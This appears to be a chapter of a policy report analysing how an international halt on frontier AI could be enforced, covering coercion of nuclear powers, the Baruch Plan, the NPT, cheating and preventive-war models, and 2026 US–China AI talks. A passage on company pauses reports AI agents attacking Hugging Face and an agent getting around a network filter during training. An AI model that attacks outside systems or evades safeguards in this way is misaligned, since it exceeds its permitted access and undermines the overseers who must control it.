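Smaller threats are easier to believe because the enforcing power loses less by carrying them out. It could threaten to stop chip exports, impose sanctions or sabotage the rival's project. Stopping chip exports is the most believable of these, since a government can do it within its own territory and it works even if the rival doesn't give in. Smugglers can undo some of the effect, however.

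Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, proposes a sequence of penalties in the same collection as Fearon's chapter. It would start with tighter controls on chips, possibly including a way to switch them off remotely, then move to tariffs, visa bans and embargoes, and finally to military action by a coalition. He wants governments to state in advance which violation would trigger which penalty, so that a country knows what it must do to avoid punishment.

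A credible threat can still fail. The United States and South Korea together have an economy about a thousand times the size of North Korea's, but years of sanctions haven't disarmed North Korea. American agents reportedly tried to use a version of Stuxnet against its nuclear programme around 2010 and failed because they couldn't reach the isolated computers. Winter-Levy and Lalwani conclude that nuclear-armed states are very hard to coerce on issues they care enough about.

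Nuclear weapons don't prevent every attack. Kritik Bakış's *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence* points out that Ukraine has struck targets connected to Russia's nuclear forces, Iran has repeatedly fired missiles at Israel, and India and Pakistan bombed each other in May 2025, all without a nuclear response. A limited strike on a data centre in a nuclear-armed country might therefore not start a nuclear war either. But Ukraine was already fighting a war for its survival, and its strikes haven't made Russia withdraw. These cases show that a country can attack a nuclear power and survive, but they don't show that it can force one to comply with its demands.

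Nuclear powers have sometimes given way when the demand was small enough. In 1962 the Soviet Union removed its missiles from Cuba after the United States blockaded the island. In return, the Americans promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to take their own missiles out of Turkey. The Soviet leaders gave up something they wanted, but kept their territory, their government and the rest of their arsenal. A demand to stop one kind of training run, but allow continued use of existing AI, would be closer to this than a demand to accept foreign police in every laboratory. The rival would find the narrower demand harder to accept if it thought the forbidden AI was its only protection against the enforcer.

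### How much superiority it would take

A great power is already strong enough to destroy any site it can find in a country without nuclear weapons, but it has no reliable way to know whether it has found them all.

To force a nuclear power to accept a halt on something it considered vital, an enforcer would need to be almost certain of destroying or blocking every weapon, and the rival would have to know this. By the arithmetic above, that might mean more than 99.99% reliability against each of several hundred weapons, in an operation nobody could rehearse. Even then, the enforcer's leaders might hold back. The United States didn't use its early monopoly on atomic bombs to stop the Soviet Union from building its own, partly because American leaders thought the public wouldn't accept an unprovoked attack. Winning a war also doesn't guarantee obedience afterwards. The Taliban returned to power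 in Afghanistan twenty years after the United States overthrew them.

Nothing published suggests that this degree of superiority is near. In 2006 Lieber and Press wrote that the United States was close to being able to disarm Russia in a surprise attack, but Russia has since modernised its forces, and American leaders still treat its arsenal as a reason for caution. Pimpale puts the danger in the mid-2030s and says it depends on one country having a large lead in AI much better than today's. An enforcing power that observed its own halt would give up the research that is supposed to produce that lead.

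## Whether the enforcing power would itself stop

An enforcing power has to persuade its rivals that it will punish violations and that it will observe the halt itself. The second is harder to demonstrate, because a government can display its missiles but can't show that it has no secret AI project. If rivals doubt that it has stopped, they will expect compliance to leave them defenceless against the kind of AI they gave up.

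### Why rivals would doubt it

The enforcing power's intelligence agencies would want the best AI available, including successors to the general-purpose models that solved Zero Energy. They would probably ask for an exception, and if the government refused, some of their staff might go ahead without one. President Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969 and soon extended the ban to toxins. In 1975 a Senate committee revealed that CIA officers had kept about 11 grams of shellfish poison anyway, and a copy of a model's weights would be easier to keep.

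The enforcer might also have a legitimate reason to continue its own AI research. The people who build its tools for finding covert projects have to understand what those projects could do. Even under MIRI's draft treaty, the technical body would develop better ways of monitoring chips, test new models and watch for new prompting methods that make old models more capable. To outsiders, this work would look much like the research that the treaty prohibits.

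Successful enforcement increases the enforcer's temptation to keep developing frontier AI in secret. A secret project might gain a lead of a few months in an open race, but it could gain a lead of years if everyone else had stopped, and nobody would be ready to respond. The enforcer would also know where inspectors look, because it would employ many of them.

Dodge and Hochberg argue that American institutions ruled out cheating on Cold War arms agreements while those agreements were in force. Courts, journalists and leakers make large illegal programmes hard to sustain in a democracy. But the shellfish poison stayed hidden for about five years, and the secret collection of Americans' phone records lasted longer. Foreign leaders would also have to trust these protections without being able to test them. Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China each to assume that the other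 is hiding chips.

### A simple model of the temptation

Suppose a government gains G if it cheats undetected, loses L if it is caught, and neither gains nor loses if it complies. If the chance of detection is p, cheating yields (1 − p)G − pL on average. A government that calculates this way will comply only if p is greater than G/(G + L). If the gain is nine times the loss, the chance of detection has to be above 90%.

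Nobody has measured G or L, so the model shows only how they interact. An enforcing power would be hard to deter because G is large when it has no competing rivals, and L is small if no one is strong enough to punish it. If G were 99 times L, even a 98% chance of detection wouldn't deter it. Outside inspectors would struggle to get close to that detection rate, since nobody could completely rule out a hidden site of even 100,000 H100-equivalents.

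Fear of the AI itself can lower G. Let r be the leaders' estimate of the chance that a superintelligence would escape their control. If an obedient superintelligence is worth V and a disobedient one does harm D, then G = (1 − r)V − rD. The table keeps V at nine times the penalty and assumes that D is ten times V.

| Leaders' estimate of the risk | Value of undetected cheating (penalty = 1) | Chance of detection needed |
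|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9.0 | 90% |
| 1% | 8.0 | 89% |
| 5% | 4.1 | 80% |
| 8% | 1.1 | 52% |
| 9.1% or more | Zero or less | None |

Leaders who put the risk of disaster at 10%, a common estimate among experts, wouldn't cheat on the halt even if nobody were watching. Leaders who put it at 1% need almost as much watching as those who see no risk. Whether leaders would cheat also depends on how bad they think a disaster would be. If they thought it would be only as bad as success would be good, they would be tempted to cheat at any risk below 50%.

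A halt that lasted decades would pass through many leaders. If each of five successive presidents had a 10% chance of doubting the halt and cheating on it, the chance that at least one would cheat would be 41%. One such president could be enough, because a secret project might finish within a single term.

Leaders who take the danger seriously might still cheat for fear that someone else already has. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that world leaders may weigh the danger of a covert project against "the risk of nullifying the agreement and building ASI themselves". In the model, a leader who sees a 10% risk of disaster has no reason to cheat as long as everyone else complies. But a rival's hidden project might carry the same risk and, if it stayed under control, harm him as much as his own success would benefit him. In that case, if he expected to finish first, he would do better to build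 once the chance of the rival succeeding rose above about 5%. Leaders therefore have to be convinced of the danger and also believe that other leaders are convinced.

### The Baruch Plan

The United States faced this problem in 1946, when it was the only country with atomic bombs. In September 1945, Stimson had warned in *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman* that the American monopoly would almost certainly drive the Soviet Union into a "secret armament race of a rather desperate character". He thought it mattered less whether the Soviets got the bomb in four years or twenty than whether they would be cooperative partners when they did.

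A group that included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer drew up the first American plan, the *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946). It proposed that an international agency control the dangerous parts of the nuclear industry and that the United States reveal what it knew in stages, starting with what other countries needed to judge whether the plan could work. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the plan relied on openness and cooperation rather than immediate punishment.

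Truman then asked the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations, and Baruch made it tougher. *The Baruch Plan* (Baruch, 1946), presented on 14 June, proposed an International Atomic Development Authority that would own or manage every dangerous activity, starting with the uranium mines, and would license and inspect the rest. Countries that broke the rules would face swift punishment, and no great power could use its Security Council veto to protect a violator. Baruch justified this by the short time available. A country starting from nothing might need several years to make a bomb, but one that seized the Authority's plant on its territory might need only 12 months, or less if it had prepared in secret.

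Under Baruch's offer, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only when the control system was working and the penalties were settled. Baruch gave no date, and he made the offer subject to American constitutional processes, which presumably meant the Senate could refuse.

Baruch believed the Authority had to do the most advanced research itself. He said it "must itself be the world's leader" in atomic knowledge because it couldn't recognise misuse that it didn't understand. It alone would be allowed to do research on atomic explosives. An AI enforcer could use the same argument to justify continuing frontier research. Baruch at least proposed giving this privilege to an international body instead of his own government.

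Meanwhile the United States kept making bombs. *Tolman on the immediate cessation of bomb manufacture* (2012) describes how Baruch's scientific adviser, the physicist Richard Tolman, analysed whether the country should stop at once. On 1 July, 17 days after Baruch's speech, the United States exploded a bomb at Bikini Atoll. Its stockpile grew from about nine bombs in 1946 to about 170 in 1949.

The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied on 19 June with a plan that reversed the order. His *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons* (1946) proposed that countries first ban atomic weapons. They would destroy all existing ones within three months of signing, according to the cable *Australian Delegation, United Nations, to Department of External Affairs*. Since only the United States had any, it would have disarmed at once in return for a Soviet promise.

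Other delegates saw the weakness. *Soviet's Proposal*, a newspaper report in Papers Past, records the Dutch delegate's point that thirty countries had signed a protocol against gas and germ warfare in 1925, yet all the major states had continued their research and held great stocks during the war. Smith (1946), in *The Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Smith) to the Secretary of State*, called Gromyko's proposal "thoroughly disingenuous" and said it obscured the basic issue of inspection. Gromyko answered in August that no inspection could guarantee peace and that no country had the right to tell others to "accept our plan" or have no agreement (*Atomic Energy Control*, Papers Past). Delegates also criticized the American plan, privately calling its veto clause "unrealistic", according to Time's *Faces to the Sun*.

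Each plan would have protected the country that proposed it and left the other side to take the risk. Baruch's plan would have opened Soviet mines and factories to inspectors while the United States still had bombs, and Gromyko's would have required the United States to give up its bombs before anyone had checked what the Soviet Union was doing.

Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* draws on papers from Stalin's files to describe how the Soviet side handled the talks. In October the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, told the UN that the plan was a device for keeping the American monopoly. A scientific adviser had warned him that the Soviet position looked weak because it seemed to oppose verification altogether. Stalin then approved a call for permanent international inspection, but within the Security Council system, where he had a veto. At the end of the year ten members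 of the UN's atomic commission voted for a report containing Baruch's proposals, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Truman, in *Letter Accepting Resignation of Bernard M. Baruch*, called the vote a tribute to the plan's fairness, but it had no effect because the Soviet Union could block the plan in the Security Council. The Soviets tested their own bomb in August 1949.

*You need to know about the Baruch Plan*, a recent essay that applies the story to superintelligence, calls the American offer to disarm a "pinky promise". The criticism is fair, but a better offer might also have failed. Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up, and that Stalin understood Truman wouldn't give up atomic weapons. The failure shows that a rival that wants to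 refuse has a good excuse when the other side's abstention isn't believable, but it doesn't prove that American abstention would have won Soviet consent. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), which studied these negotiations for lessons about other technologies, concluded that support for radical schemes of control can be "tenuous and cynical".

A halt on AI would be easier in one respect, because no country yet has a superintelligence to give up, whereas the United States had to give up a weapon it possessed. But the leading country would still have more chips, better models and more experienced researchers than anyone else, and could resume the race with a lead.

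### The promise in Article VI

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, is a precedent for the strongest countries promising restraint. Countries without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them and to accept inspections. In return, Article VI commits every party, including the five recognised nuclear powers, "to pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the arms race and on nuclear disarmament. Article VI sets no deadline and provides no inspectors to check compliance. In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised that countries must also bring those negotiations to a conclusion.

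More than fifty years later, all five still have nuclear weapons. The world total fell from about 70,000 warheads in 1986 to about 12,000, mostly through separate agreements between Washington and Moscow, but China's arsenal is growing. In 2017, 122 countries voted for a treaty banning nuclear weapons, partly out of frustration with Article VI. No nuclear-armed state has joined it.

Yet the bargain behind the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has mostly held. The treaty has 191 parties, and only North Korea has announced its withdrawal and then tested a bomb. Many countries had little use for nuclear weapons or were protected by an ally that had them. This record suggests that an enforcer could disappoint smaller countries for decades without losing their cooperation. It is less encouraging about great powers, because the treaty never required China or the Soviet Union to go without nuclear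 weapons while the United States kept its own. A halt on AI would have to bind at least two great powers, and even one exception could defeat its purpose.

### Self-restraint in 2026

Anthropic provided some evidence in 2026 of how long leaders in a race will hold back voluntarily. It had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February it dropped that pledge and said it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Its leaders recognise the danger, and Scher and colleagues cite Amodei's estimate of a 10–25% chance that something goes catastrophically wrong for civilisation. In the model, people with that estimate should stop if they trust others to stop as well, but Anthropic evidently lacked that trust.

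Companies have stopped some work after accidents. When its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August, according to *Path to Astra*. Anthropic halted outside cyber tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. In September an OpenAI agent got around a network filter during training. OpenAI said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models, and then, according to Reuters, shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

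These pauses cost the companies money, so they are evidence of restraint. But each company chose when to stop, what to exempt and when it could resume. By 1 December AISI had tested a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra. The test results don't show when OpenAI trained it, so a rival would have had to take the company's word for how complete the pause had been. The pauses also followed incidents that made the danger obvious. A successful halt would prevent such incidents, and leaders might then forget why they had stopped.

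The Trump administration has not promised to stop developing frontier AI. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit, but it is voluntary and can't be enforced in court. A few days earlier, CBS News reported, he had said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". In February 2025, his vice-president told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, according to Dodge and Hochberg. A later president who did promise to stop would have to convince foreign governments that American policy wouldn't change back at the next election.

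### Remedies

Some remedies would make cheating easier to detect, while others would reduce what a cheat could gain.

The enforcing power could accept the inspections it imposes on others. Under the draft treaty, American and Chinese inspectors would both monitor ordinary data centres. Sites that matter to national security would have more automated checks and less physical access for foreigners, though an intelligence agency would be most likely to cheat there. Each country would also have to approve the inspectors for any short-notice visit, and would face at most 20 such visits a year. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain why governments would insist on limits like these. Military and civilian AI are often identical in function, so an inspector who could verify a limit would also learn military and economic secrets.

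Scher suggests that an international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, could issue the search warrants he recommends, because national courts might go easy on their own side. Leaders could also declare publicly that covert AI development is a serious offence even if a superior ordered it. His precedent is a 1973 order in which the CIA director told all employees to report activities outside the agency's charter. The CIA's secret stock of shellfish poison didn't come to light until two years later, so such orders seem useful but unreliable.

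Equal inspection also requires someone who can penalize cheating. If China caught the United States cheating, it could leave the treaty and resume the race, which is a serious penalty. A single state with a decisive strategic advantage could expel the inspectors. L is close to zero for such a state, and better inspection would expose its cheating without preventing it.

**Joint control.** The two powers could instead give each other a hold over their chips. Scher and colleagues mention three ways to do this, without including any of them in their draft:

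- Each country could install switches in the other's data centres that shut them down permanently.
- New chips could need regular approval from several countries to keep working.
- Important data centres could be in third countries, which could seize or destroy them if the owner left the agreement.

All three would reduce G, because a country that cheated openly would lose its declared chips. They would also avoid Baruch's problem of who goes first, since both sides could give up control on the same day. But an American president would have to let Beijing turn off data centres that American hospitals and banks might depend on, and China's leaders would have to give Washington the same power. A hacker might also gain control of the switches. None of the three would affect hidden chips, which a secret project would rely on.

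If governments destroyed their AI chips and the factories that make them, other countries would have much more reason to believe that the leading power had stopped, because it would have given up the means to race. But destruction would also make hidden chips more valuable. A secret cluster of 10,000 chips is small compared with the millions that governments could otherwise keep under supervision. If those millions were destroyed, the secret cluster could be the largest in the world, and its owner would have no rival to fear. Destruction would therefore work best after a very thorough search for hidden chips, which is also when governments would need it least. The world would also lose the useful work that existing AI does.

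The enforcing power could continue only the AI work it needed for enforcement, under public rules. The draft treaty's exemptions for specialised uses are a model, since either leading power could veto them. An exemption for software that recognises data centres in satellite pictures would be fairly safe, because such software has no general abilities that could be diverted to other uses. An exemption for cyber agents would be much more dangerous, because the best ones are general-purpose systems.

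Exemptions also create suspicion. The treaty banning biological weapons permits defensive research, and in 2001 the *New York Times* revealed that the CIA had built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet, without live germs, to study the threat. American officials called the work defensive, while some arms control experts thought it broke the treaty. Doing exempt work in a joint laboratory would help settle such disputes. But if Chinese officials could examine the software the United States used to search for hidden data centres, they would also learn what it misses.

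## Whether preparing to enforce would provoke a race or an attack

An enforcing power would need years to build its surveillance and weapons. Its rivals would be watching, and they might speed up their own AI work or attack before the enforcer was ready. Critch raised this worry about AI labs, and it applies to governments too. Nobody can test it directly, so the evidence consists of a theory of why states attack growing rivals, some decisions made during and after the Cold War, and what the American and Chinese governments did in 2026.

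### Tools with two uses

Strategists call this problem the security dilemma. When one state does something to make itself safer, other states feel less safe, and their response can leave everybody worse off. In 1978 the political scientist Robert Jervis argued that the dilemma is worst when attacking is easier than defending and nobody can tell whether a state is preparing to attack or to defend itself.

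Many of the tools for enforcing a halt could also be used to attack a rival's military. Radar satellites that can spot a new data centre can also look for missile trucks. An AI agent that can enter a laboratory's network might be able to enter an air-defence network, and a bomb that can reach computers inside a mountain can also reach a command bunker there. A rival could count the satellites and bombers, but it couldn't know how they would be used in a crisis.

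Other tools, such as registers of AI chips and inspections of chip factories, are much less alarming because they don't help a state find submarines or shoot down missiles. MIRI's treaty relies mostly on tools like these, so it gives great powers less to fear than Turchin's plan for one state to gain superiority first and police AI afterwards.

### Why a state might attack a growing rival

A preventive attack is meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, while a preemptive attack is launched in the belief that the other side is about to strike. Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, notes that preemptive war may be legal but preventive war usually isn't. Officials often call strikes on nuclear programmes preemptive, though nearly all have been preventive.

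War destroys things that both sides value, so there is usually a bargain that would leave both better off than fighting. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) asks why rational leaders sometimes fail to reach it. They may hide how strong or determined they are, because bluffing can win a better deal. They may also face a commitment problem, in which a deal would suit both sides but neither can be trusted to keep it. Fearon traced preventive war to the commitment problem, arguing that a rival's growth leads to war only if the rival can't make a believable promise about how it will behave once it is strong.

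Suppose an enforcer is building AI-enabled forces, and a threatened state must decide whether to attack before those forces are ready. Both want control over frontier AI, including whose data centres may operate and whose inspectors may enter. There are two periods, one before the forces are ready and one after, and full control during either is worth 1. A war now would give the winner control in both. The threatened state has a 0.8 chance of winning now, perhaps by wrecking the enforcer's data centres and chip supply, but only a 0.1 chance once the forces are ready. In a war, each side would lose lives, equipment and trade worth 0.1.

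If the threatened state attacks now, it can expect 0.8 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.5. If it waits, the enforcer can offer it at most everything in the first period, which is worth 1. In the second period, the threatened state could expect only 0.1 − 0.1 = 0 from a war, so the enforcer would no longer need to concede anything. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1, so the threatened state attacks.

Both sides would do better under a deal that gave the threatened state 1.6 and the enforcer 0.4 than in a war, from which the enforcer can expect only 0.3. But the enforcer would have to hand over at least 0.6 of the 1.6 in the second period, when it would be strong enough to refuse, so the threatened state has no reason to believe the offer.

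| Chance of winning now | Chance of winning later | Cost of war | Value of attacking now | Value of waiting, at most | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 1.0 | Attack |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.0 | Peace |
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 1.6 | Peace |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.6 | 1.0 | Peace |

Peace holds if the threatened state has only an even chance of winning now, because the enforcer can offer it more than it would gain by fighting. It also holds if that state's chance would fall only slightly, from 0.8 to 0.7. A war cost of 1 means fighting does as much harm as losing all control for a whole period, and any value above 0.6 prevents the attack. Nuclear retaliation would do far more harm than that, so the model suggests that a nuclear-armed enforcer needn't fear an open assault. It has more to fear from covert sabotage, which exposes the attacker to little harm.

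The model also implies that any plan to enforce a halt through superiority works only if the balance of power shifts a long way, but a big shift gives rivals the most reason to attack early. A small shift would be safer but wouldn't make a great power comply.

The threatened state wouldn't know whether the new forces would work. If they didn't, it would keep its 0.8 chance and could expect 0.7 in the second period. With the numbers in the first row, it would attack if it thought the forces had more than about a 29% chance of working. An enforcer could therefore provoke an attack with a programme that would probably have failed.

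Powell (2006) argued that the same mechanism explains preventive and preemptive attacks, because both follow from a large, rapid shift in power. In a preemptive attack, the shift is the sudden weakening a state would suffer if a surprise strike destroyed its missiles. An enforcer that could nearly disarm a rival would therefore create both dangers. The rival would have years to consider a preventive attack, and in any later crisis it would be under pressure to use its missiles before it lost them. In his chapter of the collection, Fearon thinks leaders are unlikely to plan a first strike in cold blood and worries more about mutual fear of being struck first.

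### Strikes that governments decided against

While the United States had the only atomic bombs, some Americans wanted to use force to keep it that way. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, wrote in January 1946 that if the United States were realistic, it would destroy an unfriendly country's capacity to make atomic weapons before that country became a threat. In 1950, a year after the first Soviet test, Navy Secretary Francis Matthews said Americans should be willing to become "aggressors for peace". The administration disowned his speech. The Air Force suspended the head of its war college after he told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet atomic sites in a week.

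NSC-68, a review of American strategy that April, rejected preventive war. It argued that an atomic attack wouldn't make the Soviet Union surrender, that the Soviet army could still overrun most of Europe and Asia, and that many Americans would find the idea repugnant. In the model's terms, the chance of winning was too low and the cost too high. Eisenhower's administration formally rejected preventive war in 1954, though the American nuclear arsenal was still far larger than the Soviet one.

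China was much weaker. In July 1963 President Kennedy's envoy raised China's nuclear programme with the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, who showed no interest in acting against it. A State Department study in 1964 concluded that a Chinese bomb would change the military balance too little to justify the risks of an attack. President Johnson's senior advisers decided against an unprovoked strike that September, a month before China's first test. The Americans had expected a plutonium bomb, but fallout from the test showed that it used enriched uranium, so a strike based on what they knew might have missed the plant that made the bomb's fuel.

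In 1969, after fighting on the Chinese border, a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how Washington would react to a Soviet attack on China's nuclear sites. The Soviet Union did not attack either. These cases fit the model fairly well, although three decisions are a small sample. The countries whose nuclear programmes were attacked, Iraq, Syria and Iran, had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

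Japan is a worse precedent for an enforcer. In the summer of 1941 the United States cut off Japan's oil to make it stop its conquests in Asia. Japan had bought most of its oil from America, and its navy could see its reserves would run down while the American fleet grew. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December. Mueller cites this as a case of strategic desperation driving a state into a disastrous war, and thinks China's leaders might feel similarly desperate if they were about to lose the race to AGI decisively.

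Cutting off chips is less drastic than cutting off oil, because China's economy can run without the best American chips and China is building its own. Years of American export controls have led to trade retaliation but not war. But those controls haven't been part of an open effort to gain the power to disarm China.

### The reaction to missile defence

Missile defences can look like preparation for an attack, because a state that strikes first has to stop only the few enemy missiles that survive its strike. The United States and the Soviet Union therefore agreed in the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 to limit their defences to two sites each, and later to one.

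In December 2001 President George W. Bush announced that the United States would leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty because, he said, it needed protection from terrorists and rogue states. The system the United States built to protect its territory has a few dozen interceptors, while Russia has more than 1,500 deployed strategic warheads. Russia responded mildly at first. Putin called the withdrawal a mistake that didn't threaten Russian security, although Russia abandoned the START II arms reduction treaty as soon as the withdrawal took effect.

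In 2018 Putin unveiled several weapons designed to get past American defences, including Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that could cross an ocean. He presented them as an answer to the US withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. According to Fearon, Russian concerns about missile defence appear to have contributed to these weapons, though Putin also had reasons to exaggerate the American threat, and Russia might have built them anyway.

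Russia's reaction to US missile defence is probably the closest precedent for how a great power would react to an enforcement system. The United States said its defences were aimed at small states, and they couldn't have stopped a full Russian attack, but Russia still worried about what they might become. It responded by building weapons over many years and never attacked the interceptors, which suggests that preparing to enforce a halt is more likely to provoke an arms race than an attack.

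### Whether states would race anyway

An article for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that the United States and China are already in a "suicide region". Both know that AGI may be unsafe, but each is more afraid that the other will get it first. Because the winner would keep the benefits while everyone would share the risk of extinction, the rational choice is to ignore the risk and race. If that's right, preparing to enforce a halt could hardly make the race worse.

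The argument for joining a race is strongest if one country's restraint wouldn't reduce the danger. But two countries racing each other might take more risks than one working alone. Suppose winning has a value of 1, losing −1, and extinction −D. A state that stays out is sure to lose, and the rival's project brings a 10% risk of extinction. If the state joins, it has an even chance of winning, but the haste raises the risk to 20%. Joining then has an expected value of −0.2D, and staying out has an expected value of −0.9 − 0.1D. Joining is better only if extinction is less than nine times as bad as losing. A leader who thought extinction was much worse than that would stay out even if the rival never stopped.

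The Lowy article assumes that leaders would consider certain defeat the worse outcome and that the winner takes nearly everything. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) modeled the race mathematically and found that shared and growing dangers, such as misaligned AI, could create conditions for cooperation. Even the Lowy article doesn't call the race inescapable. It concludes that governments have to change the game because they can't rely on trust. A halt that both sides could verify would do that.

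### Whether AI shifts power fast enough

The model predicts war only if the shift is large, fast and foreseeable, and several strategists doubt that AI will cause such a shift. Fearon points out that even a brilliant new weapon design requires factories, training and thousands of small decisions before an army can use it. Mueller didn't expect AGI before the 2030s, and thought it would then take more than a few years to spread through economies and armed forces. Vaynman and Volpe expect the leading countries to reach the main milestones close together, so no one would have much time to exploit a lead.

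These forecasts date from 2025, and AI has advanced quickly since. The argument about factories still holds for missiles and submarines but is weak for cyberattacks, where AI agents improved sharply in 2026.

Uncertainty about a rival's progress may also prevent attacks. Mazarr finds it hard to imagine intelligence about another country's AI being reliable enough to justify starting a war, partly because there is no obvious point at which to strike. Kreps, by contrast, thinks the long, ambiguous period before AGI is the main danger because governments may misjudge each other. She suggests that a faster and more open race could be safer. Brundage objects that fierce competition already encourages companies to cut corners on safety.

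China may not want to attack at all, since an attack would interrupt American work that it could copy. Mueller suggests that China might prefer to let the Americans go first, steal or copy what they learn, and put AI to use better than they do.

Leaders' beliefs about AGI matter more than the facts, because leaders decide whether to attack before anyone knows how powerful it will be. Burdette and Demelash set out the variables that affect the risk of preventive war over AGI in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The newsletter Import AI summed up their answer as "Yes, if people believe in powerful AI", and saw a dilemma in this, since people who warn leaders about AI's power may also give them a reason to attack. The forum post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* concludes from Fearon's theory that there is a significant risk of war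 before one state builds superintelligence.

Some leaders already talk as if the shift will be decisive. According to The Business Times' *Bessent hails ‘very successful’ China talks on AI, trade*, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has warned that "there is no day after tomorrow" if China wins the AI race. Mueller advises governments that are ahead not to oversell AGI's military potential, though he admits companies seeking investment have strong reasons to exaggerate it.

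Campaigners for a halt need leaders to take AI's power seriously, but warnings about that power could also provoke a race or an attack. Leaders who expect AI to escape everyone's control have a reason to stop and to want others to stop, while those who expect it to obey its owners have a reason to race or attack.

### The US–China dialogue

Bessent met China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York on 20 September 2026 and proposed that the two countries notify each other of security incidents involving AI. Five days later, during Xi's state visit to Washington, the two governments agreed to set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents. According to the official statements in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), they planned to talk again in November. The American statement calls the talks the "Super Intelligence" dialogue,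 using Trump's preferred name for AI.

In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the China specialist Paul Triolo says a likely trigger for a notification would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to systems in either country. Both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree which ones to pass on. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the limited results of the September summit may be close to the most the relationship can support. The United States is ahead, but China is near enough to believe it can catch up.

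Bessent told a New York audience in November that the two countries also expected to exchange methods of testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, Russia's state news agency. The new American limits on remote access to chips followed a few days later. They require licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, and China threatened countermeasures, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*.

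Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. They agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), which doesn't explain what these were. The clearest result was the agreement on human involvement in military decisions. In an interview reported by AsiaOne, Bessent described it as meaning that AI shouldn't be autonomous in "major military actions", which leaves open whether it could be in smaller ones. He also said American labs had to keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. The presidents were due to meet again at a summit in Miami in mid-December.

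The incident channel could help with misunderstandings. If an American agent strayed into a Chinese military network, the United States could quickly say so, although China might not believe it. The channel would help much less with the commitment problem. Neither government has promised to limit its AI, and the United States openly intends to stay ahead, so China would still worry about how the United States would use a larger lead.

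### Making enforcement less threatening

An enforcer can reduce the danger by making sure that its rivals wouldn't lose much by waiting.

The enforcer could announce in advance what it would punish, as Brundage recommends, and what limits it would accept on its own forces. He distinguishes a threat tied to well-defined safety standards from a strike that happens partly because no such standards exist. But as Mueller points out, a rival can safely go right up to a clear limit. Limits on the enforcer's own forces would have to cover things that other countries can count, such as long-range missiles or interceptors.

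The enforcer could also promise to leave other countries' nuclear forces alone. That would keep a rival's later chance from falling far, as in the third row of the table. The enforcer would have to give up hope of disarming a great power, but it has little hope of that anyway.

The ABM Treaty restricted missile interceptors but barred each side from interfering with the satellites the other used to check compliance. States may therefore tolerate close surveillance if a treaty limits what the watching state can do next. A halt could copy this by protecting the satellites that look for data centres while restricting the weapons that could destroy those data centres.

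Another possibility is to build the surveillance system jointly. President Reagan offered to share his missile defence technology with the Soviet Union once it existed. At their 1986 summit in Reykjavik, Mikhail Gorbachev replied that he couldn't take this seriously from a country that wouldn't share equipment for dairies. With an offer to share later, the weaker side has to trust the stronger one. If both sides build and operate the system, each has the same information from the start. Both would learn the system's weaknesses, though, so it would be better suited to watching third countries. Mueller suggests that even a group of countries without China might reassure Beijing somewhat if America's allies seemed likely to restrain the United States.

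Vaynman and Volpe propose that the leading states and companies form a kind of cartel and agree to make military AI recognisable, for example by running it on distinct hardware. Enforcement software could also run on such hardware, which would help inspectors check that nobody had connected it to weapons. But the enforcer could keep an unmarked copy of the software elsewhere.

Whether the enforcer builds monitoring or weapons first may matter most. If it began with chip registers and inspections, and developed new weapons only if these failed, other governments could see how it treated suspects before they had much to fear from it. Small countries would still have reason to comply, because existing weapons are enough to threaten them. A great power could use the delay to hide chips or improve its defences. That would be a loss for the enforcer, though a small one if the new weapons couldn't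 have coerced the great power anyway.
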